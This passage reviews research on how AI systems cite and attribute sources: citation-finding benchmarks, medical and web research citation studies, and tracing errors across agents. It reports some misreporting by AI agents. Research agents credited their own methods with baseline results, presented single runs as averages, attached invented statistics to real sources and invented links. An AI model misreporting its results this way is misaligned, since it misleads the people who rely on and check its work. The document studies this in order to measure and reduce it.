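*CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) examined 50 passages from each of four older, automatically compiled datasets and found only 21% of the passages usable. About 37% could refer to several papers, and 29% did not use the cited paper as evidence for a claim. The other 14% revealed the answer, for example by naming the cited authors.

Four graduate students picked passages from recent machine learning papers by hand, keeping only those that at least two of them considered clear. They removed 124 passages for which GPT-4o could name the cited paper from memory, which left 130. Twenty other experts, given two minutes per passage, found the cited paper for 69.7% of a sample.

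GPT-4o scored 35.3% when it could search for papers and read them. In a sample of its errors, half came from misreading the passage. In another 18%, it chose a paper that discussed the correct one instead of the correct paper itself. The newer o1-preview scored 61.3% with the same tools. It also scored 38.7% without tools, which Press and colleagues attribute to memorization. Their filter had removed only the papers that GPT-4o had memorized.

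*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has since improved on these results by adding a tool that searches the full text of papers. With this tool, the open model DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.1%, close to the human score.

### How CiteAlign was built

CiteME is small, and its passages become easier to memorize as they age. Four of the people behind CiteGuard worked on a larger successor, which Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, call CiteAlign. It has 7,607 passages from papers at five computer science conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software collects them in three steps:

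1. It finds sentences with exactly one citation and replaces the citation with a placeholder.
2. It reads the matching entry in the bibliography and looks up the paper in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific literature.
3. It searches Semantic Scholar using only words from the passage, and keeps the passage if the cited paper is among the first 20 results of at least one search.

The third step makes sure that a model can find the answer. It also excludes papers that are hard to find, so scores are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary sample of citations.

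For the main test, Choi and colleagues drew 60 passages from the 2025 papers of each conference. They drew the training data from 2024 passages and excluded from the test any passage whose cited paper was the answer to a 2024 passage. A manual check of 100 test passages found ten with the wrong paper recorded as the answer and one that was itself a bibliography entry. They corrected the ten and removed the bibliography entry, leaving 299 test passages. They also improved the software, and a fresh sample of 100 passages from the rest of the collection contained one error.

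The biomedical test uses the same software on open-access articles from 2025. This produced 51 passages on medical imaging and 93 on cancer genomics, or 143 in total after removing a duplicate.

To score an answer, a program compares the answer's Semantic Scholar identifier with the cited paper's. The same paper can have several records, such as a preprint and a conference paper, so the program compares titles when the identifiers differ. People decided whether ambiguous titles matched.

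### Training a small model to find the source

Attricite is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, that Choi and colleagues trained for this task. For each passage, the model can choose from five actions, including searching, reading a paper and selecting an answer. It can select only papers its searches have returned, so it can't invent one.

The training used 350 passages. The model made eight attempts at each, and an attempt earned 1 point if it ended with the right paper and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for the eight attempts at that passage and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If three of the eight succeed, the average is 0.375, and the model learns to act more like those three and less like the other five. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the scores are equal and the model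 learns nothing from that passage.

These are the shares of passages for which each system chose the cited paper. Most are averages over three runs:

| System | Computer science (299) | Biomedicine (143) |
|---|---|---|
| First result of one fixed search | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| Attricite | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% | – |
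| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (one run) | 32.8% | – |

The fixed search uses the first eight informative words of the passage and no language model. It succeeds for more than a third of the computer science passages, which shows how much the collection method favours papers that are easy to find.

Training raised the score by about 10 points in computer science and 11 in biomedicine, although the training data included no biomedical papers. To locate the improvement, Choi and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

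accuracy = share of cited papers that a search returned × share of those that the model then selected.

For the untrained model this is 0.586 × 0.842 = 0.494, and for Attricite it is 0.681 × 0.877 = 0.598. Most of the gain therefore came from better searches. One passage said that a "single direction" inside a model controls whether it refuses a harmful request. The untrained model ended up searching for cognitive psychology and never found the paper, while Attricite searched for the distinctive words and found it immediately. More data did not help, as the model scored 59.0% with 1,000 training passages.

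Among the commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026, was 4 points ahead of Attricite. Choi and colleagues did not test the largest models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score is a poor measure of its ability to find papers, because 154 of its 299 attempts ended in an error. By these figures, it was right in about 68% of the attempts in which it selected a paper, but the passages in those attempts may have been easier. Choi and colleagues leave the model out of their comparisons.

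They also warn that any of the models may have encountered a test paper, an earlier preprint or its listing during original training. Separating the years only keeps the test papers out of Attricite's extra training. A 2025 paper can also cite work several years old, and a model that has memorized the cited paper's title can type it into the search engine. CiteAlign has no filter like CiteME's for answers recalled from memory. The comparison between Qwen3-4B and Attricite is still fair, because both started with the same knowledge, but their differences from GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma could partly reflect each model's original training data.

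### When several papers support the claim

One CiteAlign passage says that FlashAttention, a technique for speeding up language models, uses a graphics processor's memory more efficiently, and it cites the paper on the second version, FlashAttention-2. Qwen3-4B and Attricite both chose the paper on the original version in all three runs, which the benchmark counted as wrong. Choi and colleagues consider this a real error, since the passage cites a particular version. Yet the original paper's title describes the technique as "Fast and Memory-Efficient", so a reader could probably check the claim there just as well. The models didn't find the author's source, but they may well have found one that supports the claim.

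In the manual check of 100 passages, the reviewers found a plausible alternative source for 15. A system that found every suitable paper but picked at random between two in these 15 cases would score about 92.5% instead of 100%. The reviewers also judged that 68 of the original citations supported the claim directly, five supported it partly, 20 only gave background, and six were merely related to the topic.

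For CiteGuard, Choi and colleagues had at least two annotators judge the papers that models suggested for CiteME passages. An alternative was acceptable if it provided evidence at least as strong as the original citation. The table compares the two ways of scoring a model's first suggestion:

| Model | Matches the author's citation | Matches any citation the annotators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% |
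| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2% | 48.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% |

Accepting alternatives raised every score and removed DeepSeek-R1's lead over Kimi-K2. The size of the increases is uncertain. The percentages in the last column don't correspond to whole numbers of passages out of 130, so they probably cover only some of the passages, perhaps different ones for each model. The annotators agreed with each other 72.7% of the time. Still, alternatives were common even though the benchmark's makers had tried to exclude ambiguous passages, so counting only exact matches with the author's citation probably understates how often a model finds a suitable source.

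Authors can also cite a paper that does not support their statement. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a small model that checks biomedical citations and was used on 57,000 pairs of statements and cited articles from clinical guidelines. In one pair, the guideline reported an improvement in patients' physical function after 12 weeks, but the cited article did not support that result. A hidden-citation benchmark built from this guideline would reward a model for repeating the mistake.

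### Numbers in papers written by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers about them. The source of a number in such a paper is an entry in the files the agent's experiments produced. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used a public benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The release includes the agents' working files, so other researchers can trace the reported numbers. A judge model had found integrity problems in 114 of the 135 submissions, but those submissions could contain invented numbers or real ones in the wrong place.

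Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent from a paper. It also lists every number in the agent's result files, together with the label or line of text around it. An entry matches a number in the paper if it rounds to that number:

|entry − reported value| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ,

where d is the number of decimal places in the paper. For example, one paper gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The entry 0.87487 differs from this by 0.00003, less than the permitted 0.00005, so it matches.

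Finding a reported value in an agent's files proves very little by itself, because the files can contain thousands of numbers. In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its methods, and 24 entries in its files matched. When the researchers slightly altered reported values so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files.

The program therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

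score = shared words / √(words in either text × words around the reported number).

Suppose eight informative words surround the number, five label the entry, and three appear in both. That makes ten different words, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 8), or about 0.34. The program then repeats the search with up to ten nearby false values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies a number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false value. The entropy of 0.8749 scored 0.38 and passed. The best match for 0.1000 was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify 0.1000.

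To find out how often a number had the wrong source, two annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors and labelled the other 211 as follows:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| An entry gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| The value appears only for something else | 47 |
| No entry supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values attached to the wrong quantity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81% after correcting for the excess of certified numbers in the sample. Their weighted figures imply that roughly a fifth to a quarter of all numerical results in these papers were real values with the wrong source.

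In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation as the error of its method. In others, an agent credited its own method with the baseline's result, or reported the result of a single run as an average over three. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from earlier literature.

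The program's certifications are reliable, but the absence of one is uninformative. The annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications (92%). But it certified only about a third of the correctly sourced numbers, and 57 to 72% of the numbers it left uncertified were correctly sourced, according to the weighted estimates. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers in the sample but also 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. On the claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52 of the same numbers, and 51 of those were correct.

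A correctly sourced number can still come from a badly designed experiment. The study also covers only one benchmark in computing and the physical sciences, so the balance between misplaced and missing values may differ elsewhere.

### SourceCheckup

Medical questions usually have no single correct source, since many web pages describe the same treatment. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, therefore asked whether the sources a model gives support what it says, whichever pages those are. They built a system called SourceCheckup, which works as follows:

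1. GPT-4 writes a question from each of 1,200 web pages. A third come from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, a third from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a third from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate medical statements, and software downloads the sources.
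4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. An answer with six statements and two sources needs 12 comparisons.

A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the answer supports it, even if the model cited that source for something else. This is generous to the model. In another respect the rule is strict, because it does not let two sources support a statement together, as the two documents about Kinshasa and the coup do. A response counts as fully supported only if all its statements are. These were the results in early 2024:

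| Model | Supported statements | Fully supported responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The four models without web search had to recall web addresses from memory, and many of the addresses did not work. Web search solved that problem, but almost a third of the statements still lacked support.

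The unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer, and 54.3% of its answers were fully supported. If each statement had an independent 69.4% chance of support, only about 11% of answers would have been fully supported. This is partly because it gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers. Question type also mattered. Nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with about 30% for the more open-ended Reddit questions.

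Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether sources supported statements. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, it agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time. Pairs of doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with web search that the judge model had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported. So the judge model's errors probably explain only a small share of the statements marked as unsupported.

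The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and 800 questions. The newer GPT-4o with web search did about as well as GPT-4 had. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

### Later models on medical and biomedical questions

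Studies from 2026 use different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with SourceCheckup's. In *Verifiable by Construction*, 14 models answered 222 clinical questions from sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They had to follow every claim with an exact quotation that supported it. The judge model saw only the quotations, whereas SourceCheckup's judge saw the whole web page. The table shows six of the models, with all figures as shares of the model's claims:

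| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the claim at least partly | Quotation supports the claim fully | Full support after a new search for quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
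| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

For the last column, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, which raised Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of its claims, but its own quotations left out some of the evidence. This suggests that the large gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 comes mainly from how completely each model quoted. Still, a doctor who read only the quotations could not fully check most of Opus 5's claims.

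Scores were lower when models had to find research papers themselves. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved questions in biomedicine. A judge model found that, of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. A second judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%.

Both judges read only titles and abstracts, but the detail that supports a claim is often in the body of the paper, so the share with full support is probably too low. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the authors' own citations in CiteME, it accepted 17% of them after reading the abstract and 36% after reading the full text.

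In *Med-V1*, GPT-5 and GPT-4o both produced fewer supported claims than human experts. GPT-5 produced far more claims and citations than GPT-4o, but the two models had similar rates of unsupported content among citations in standard formats that could be matched to a paper.

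## Citations in research reports written from the web

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a report of several pages with links to its sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Citations are harder to test in these reports than in a short answer, because a report contains dozens of claims and nobody chose its sources in advance.

### An open set of sources

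A research agent can cite any page on the web, unlike a model that answers from documents in its prompt or from a code repository. Many pages may support the same claim. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it almost impossible to establish a definitive correct answer to a complex research question.

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 pages each, but the median Jaccard score between two reports' lists of pages was just over 0.01. Two reports that each cited 79 pages and shared two of them would score 2/156, or 0.013. If a benchmark treated one of these reports as the list of correct sources, the agent's next report would fail almost completely. The organizations, products and other names in the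 reports overlapped more (0.12). The experiment covers one agent and one prompt, and it counts two addresses for the same document as different sources.

A web page may also disappear, move behind a paywall or change between the day an agent reads it and the day a researcher checks it. A citation that fails the check may therefore have been correct when the agent wrote it.

Without a list of correct sources, researchers check the citations in a report. An ordinary program can test whether a link opens, but deciding whether the page is relevant and supports the claim takes judgement, so most benchmarks use a judge model for that.

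### Broken and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests the links in reports that ten commercial systems wrote for DeepResearch Bench. The paper counts a broken link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has a copy, because this shows that the page once existed. If the archive has no copy, the paper counts the link as hallucinated, meaning that the model probably invented the address.

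| System | Links | Broken | Probably invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
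| GPT-4.1-mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with a simple search tool (10.7% against 4.8%). But almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than six of the eight models with search, so the difference may be specific to Google's agent.

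They also describe their rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful for the rate of invented links. The archive does not hold every page, so a real page that has gone offline counts as invented if the archive has no copy of it. The reports date from 2025, so some pages may have disappeared before the check.

Newer chatbots seem to invent few links. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same categories to conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and to answers from newer models, and found that only 1 to 2% of the links were invented. These were ordinary chat answers with about one to eight links each, so the low rate may not hold for long reports.

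To compare subjects, Rao and colleagues gave three models questions from ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields. These are the shares of broken links, whether stale or invented, in some of the fields:

| Field | All three | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 10.2% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
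| History | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Economics | 6.2% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

The high average for medicine comes mainly from Claude. However, Rao and colleagues took these links from the search tools' records, such as the results Claude's search returned, and some may never have appeared in an answer. The table may therefore reflect outdated search results more than the models' choice of citations.

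Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for checking links as they wrote, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 (2.4% in a more detailed breakdown), from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, often because websites block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed.

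### From working links to supported claims

A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having 14 models write reports with the same type of research agent. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts.

The agent writes in Markdown, a text format that marks links with fixed symbols, so a program can extract the citations without a language model. The program splits the report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its links. A link at the end of a passage also applies to the sentences before it that have no link of their own, so three sentences followed by one link produce three pairs. Each pair then goes through three pass-or-fail tests:

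- **Link Works:** a program checks whether the page opens.
- **Relevant Content:** a judge model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it is on the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact Check:** a judge model decides whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. The pair fails if the page contradicts them or leaves them out, or if the judge is unsure.

Onweller and colleagues adjusted the Fact Check judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. In the results, "reports with citations" is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations:

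| Model | Reports with citations | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
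| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

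For most models, nearly every link worked and most pages were on the right topic, but the pages often didn't support the claims. A reader who clicks a few links to see whether they look reasonable would miss most of these failures.

Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but every figure in the second column is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model probably answered only 30. If so, Pixtral's scores come from five reports.

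The Fact Check scores may also be too low. The judge compares each claim with one page at a time, so a claim that needs two pages, like the one about the coup in Kinshasa, fails twice even if the model cites both. The rule for links at the end of a passage can pair a sentence with a page that the model cited only for a different sentence. The scores also depend on the choice of judge, since Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar accuracy can accept very different shares of citations.

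These problems affect the finding that citations got worse as the agent searched more. With at most two tool calls (searches or similar steps), 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's passed Fact Check. With up to 150 calls, the scores fell to 16.7% and 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that too much material makes it harder for the model to keep track of which source each fact came from. But an agent that has read more pages may also write more claims that combine several pages, and this test would mark those claims as unsupported. The scores for the two-call limit are also uncertain, because they could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude.

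### Older scores and uncited claims

Du and colleagues had obtained much higher scores a year earlier. DeepResearch Bench consists of 100 research tasks from experts in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge model extracts each statement with its link, merges repeated statements that cite the same page, and decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs that pass:

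| System (2025) | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

The two benchmarks use different agents and different rules for extracting claims and judging support. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap in scores, so the lower scores in *Cited but Not Verified* do not show that newer models cite worse.

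Citation accuracy doesn't account for claims that have no citation. *ResearcherBench* (2025) separately scores whether cited sources support their claims and how much of the report has citations. OpenAI's agent scored 0.84 on the first measure but only 0.34 on the second. Google's agent scored 0.86 and 0.59.

Some uncited claims have support in pages the system found. Amani and colleagues compared the claims in chat answers with all the pages the search returned. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53% of the claims had support only in pages the answer did not cite. These claims may have come from those pages or from the model's training.

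### Finding the agent that made the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and a main agent, called the orchestrator, turns the notes into a report. A claim can lose its citation or change its meaning at any of these stages.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a method for finding the stage at which this happened. They compare each agent's output only with the text that the agent received. Suppose the main agent receives one note that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, citing document 2, and another that a coup took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, citing document 4. It then writes that a coup took place in the Congolese capital on that date. If it cites both documents, the sentence passes. Otherwise, a judge model looks for four types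 of error in this order:

1. **Hallucination.** The judge collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, for example because the agent changed 2004 to 2005, the agent has hallucinated.
2. **Uncited input reliance.** The judge sets aside passages without a citation. If the note about the capital had none, the remaining note would no longer support the whole sentence.
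3. **Uncited output.** The notes have citations, but the agent's sentence has none.
4. **Insufficient citations.** The sentence has citations, but they leave out part of the evidence, for example by citing only document 4.

To trace an error in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues test the main agent first. If it made no mistake, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeat the test until they find an error or reach an original web page. They use the page text saved in the system's logs, so later changes to a page do not affect the test. The logs also list the addresses the system retrieved, so they can identify invented links without an archive. Outside researchers usually cannot get such logs for commercial products.

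To check the method, two annotators each classified the same 50 sentences from one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the human one exactly for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62), while the kappa between the two annotators was 0.71. The method is accurate enough to show large differences between agents, but the exact percentages are less certain.

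These are the results for AI-Q on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench:

| Agent | Share of its own output with an error | Share of the final report's errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |

The researcher made errors far more often than the main agent, yet the method traced most of the report's errors to the main agent. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the method searches backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the main agent then drops the citation for it, the method traces the error only to the main agent. The 84.7% therefore includes errors that both agents contributed to.

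About 70% of the main agent's errors involved citations and 30% were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes on 50 tasks. One was an instruction to the main agent not to use information without a citation, and the other replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the cited pages. Each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. Citation precision rose from 88% to 91% with the instruction and to 94% with the excerpts. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so its improvement could be partly due to chance.

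### One score for several models

AI-Q uses a leading model for the main agent and a small open model for the researcher. MS-Agent, another system in the study, uses GPT-5 for the main agent, GPT-5 mini to write the chapters and GPT-5 nano to summarize pages. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent, but neither figure measures a single model, because each system combines several. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes instead of web pages, which is at least partly a fault in how the system passes citations between agents.

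The third system, TrajectoryKit, runs every agent on the small model gpt-oss-20b and had a citation recall of 7.1%. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its reports, compared with about 31% for AI-Q and 11% for MS-Agent. The main agent often attached invented statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues think the weaker model is the main reason, but they did not test the same system with different models.

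The same model's citations can also vary greatly between systems. *DREAM* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Smolagents, an open-source research agent, on the English tasks of DeepResearch Bench. The reports scored higher for factuality than those of two other open-source systems, but had almost no proper citations. In Onweller and colleagues' agent, the same model produced reports with valid citations for 93% of the questions.

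The instructions for using a search tool can affect how often a model searches. Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the same 1,000 prompts with two sets of instructions. It searched the web for 634 prompts with its usual instructions and for 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. With either set, it still searched far more often than GPT-5.3-chat did, so the model also made a difference. A controlled comparison of models has to keep the instructions, the search tool and the other agents the same.

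## Differences between model families

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and training approach, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Benchmark scores often differ by 20 points or more between families. Some scores measure how well the models cite sources as they write, while others measure how well a separate attribution method finds the sources of their answers. A family can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Buchmann and Gurevych's experiments, Qwen3 models cited better than Llama models of similar size, but attribution methods that use attention weights worked better on Llama.

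### Citation scores by model

CiteControl, which gives every model the same documents and has a complete list of the evidence, allows the most direct comparison. The table shows filtered recall, which counts only the questions a model answered correctly, and the share of questions it answered correctly, all in percent:

| Model | Wrote out reasoning first | MuSiQue recall | MuSiQue correct | NeoQA recall | NeoQA correct |
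|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 87.0 | 68.6 | 93.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76.1 | 54.4 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 68.0 | 50.4 | 80.8 | 77.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 75.4 | 36.3 | 72.2 | 49.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | No | 70.1 | 50.0 | 73.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 49.1 | 29.6 | 61.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 54.3 | 36.4 | 61.6 | 55.4 |

Larger Qwen3 models generally cited better than smaller ones. Recall on MuSiQue rose from 40.9% with 1.7 billion parameters to 76.1% with 32 billion, although on NeoQA it hardly changed above 8 billion. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

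However, the two Llama models come from different releases, and the larger one also answered fewer questions correctly, which is surprising for a model almost nine times the size. It may have had trouble with the task format. Tang and colleagues compared 8- and 70-billion-parameter models from the same release, Llama 3.1, and the larger one cited better in five of six types of task. On questions that need several documents, its F1 score was 50.7 and the smaller model's was 41.6. On an artificial counting task, the scores were 63.7 and 19.2.

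All these scores are for older models. OpenAI has since released a much stronger model, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, and Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 have succeeded the Llama and Qwen models in the table. CiteControl's published results don't include any of these newer models.

### Newer models and changing rankings

*Verifiable by Construction*, from September 2026, has scores for newer models. All 14 models, from six developers, received the same sections of clinical guidelines, so differences in search cannot explain their scores. Models from the same developer often scored alike. The quotations Claude Sonnet 5 provided fully supported 36.4% of its claims. The figure was 37.1% for Claude Opus 5, 66.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 73.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM-5.2, from another developer, was close to the Claude models at 36.3%.

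Sentence length explains only part of the gap between GPT-5.4, which scored 75.6%, and the two Claude models. Longer sentences need more evidence, and both Claude models wrote many more sentences of over 35 words. But GPT-5.4 also scored higher when the researchers compared only short, only medium or only long sentences. The number of quotations doesn't explain the gap. Opus 5 gave about 1.6 quotations per claim and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 1.1.

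Claude models rank very differently across benchmarks. In *ResearchQA* (2026), which asks questions about scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the most complete answers but had the lowest citation precision of eight models because it cited too much. In Onweller and colleagues' test of 14 models on web reports, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported citations.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search, two from each of five developers. A judge model checked whether each answer faithfully reflected the cited page. The researchers also scored whether the type of source suited the subject. For example, a personal blog would fail as a source for a medical answer. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3%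 of citations and GPT-5 in 42.3%, but 30.1% of Claude Haiku's sources were unsuitable, compared with 8.0% of GPT-5's.

Seo and colleagues calculate that the developer accounts for 88 to 96% of the variation between models on their three measures, the third of which is whether a page's purpose fits the question. The two Claude models, for example, differed by less than one point on faithfulness. Seo and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to each developer's search system. The percentages are high partly because the study included only two models per developer. With so few, an ordinary calculation would attribute about 44% of the variation to the developer even if the models were paired at random. The remaining effect still looks real, but every developer supplied both the model and the search system, so the data can't separate the two. *Verifiable by Construction* found large differences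 between developers even when the sources were identical, so search is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Citing cells in a table

A source can also be a single number in a table. *VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four families of open models that can read both text and images identify such sources. Each model received a table, a question and the correct answer, and had to give the coordinates, such as B3, of the cells that supported the answer. The tables came from HiTab, a dataset in which the supporting cells are already marked. Because the benchmark supplies the answer, every model is scored on the same questions, unlike in CiteControl.

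The researchers used 200 tables for each of three formats: an image, Markdown text and JSON, which stores data as nested labels and values. These are the shares of correct attributions for some of the models, in percent:

| Model | Image | Markdown | Markdown, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 16.6 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
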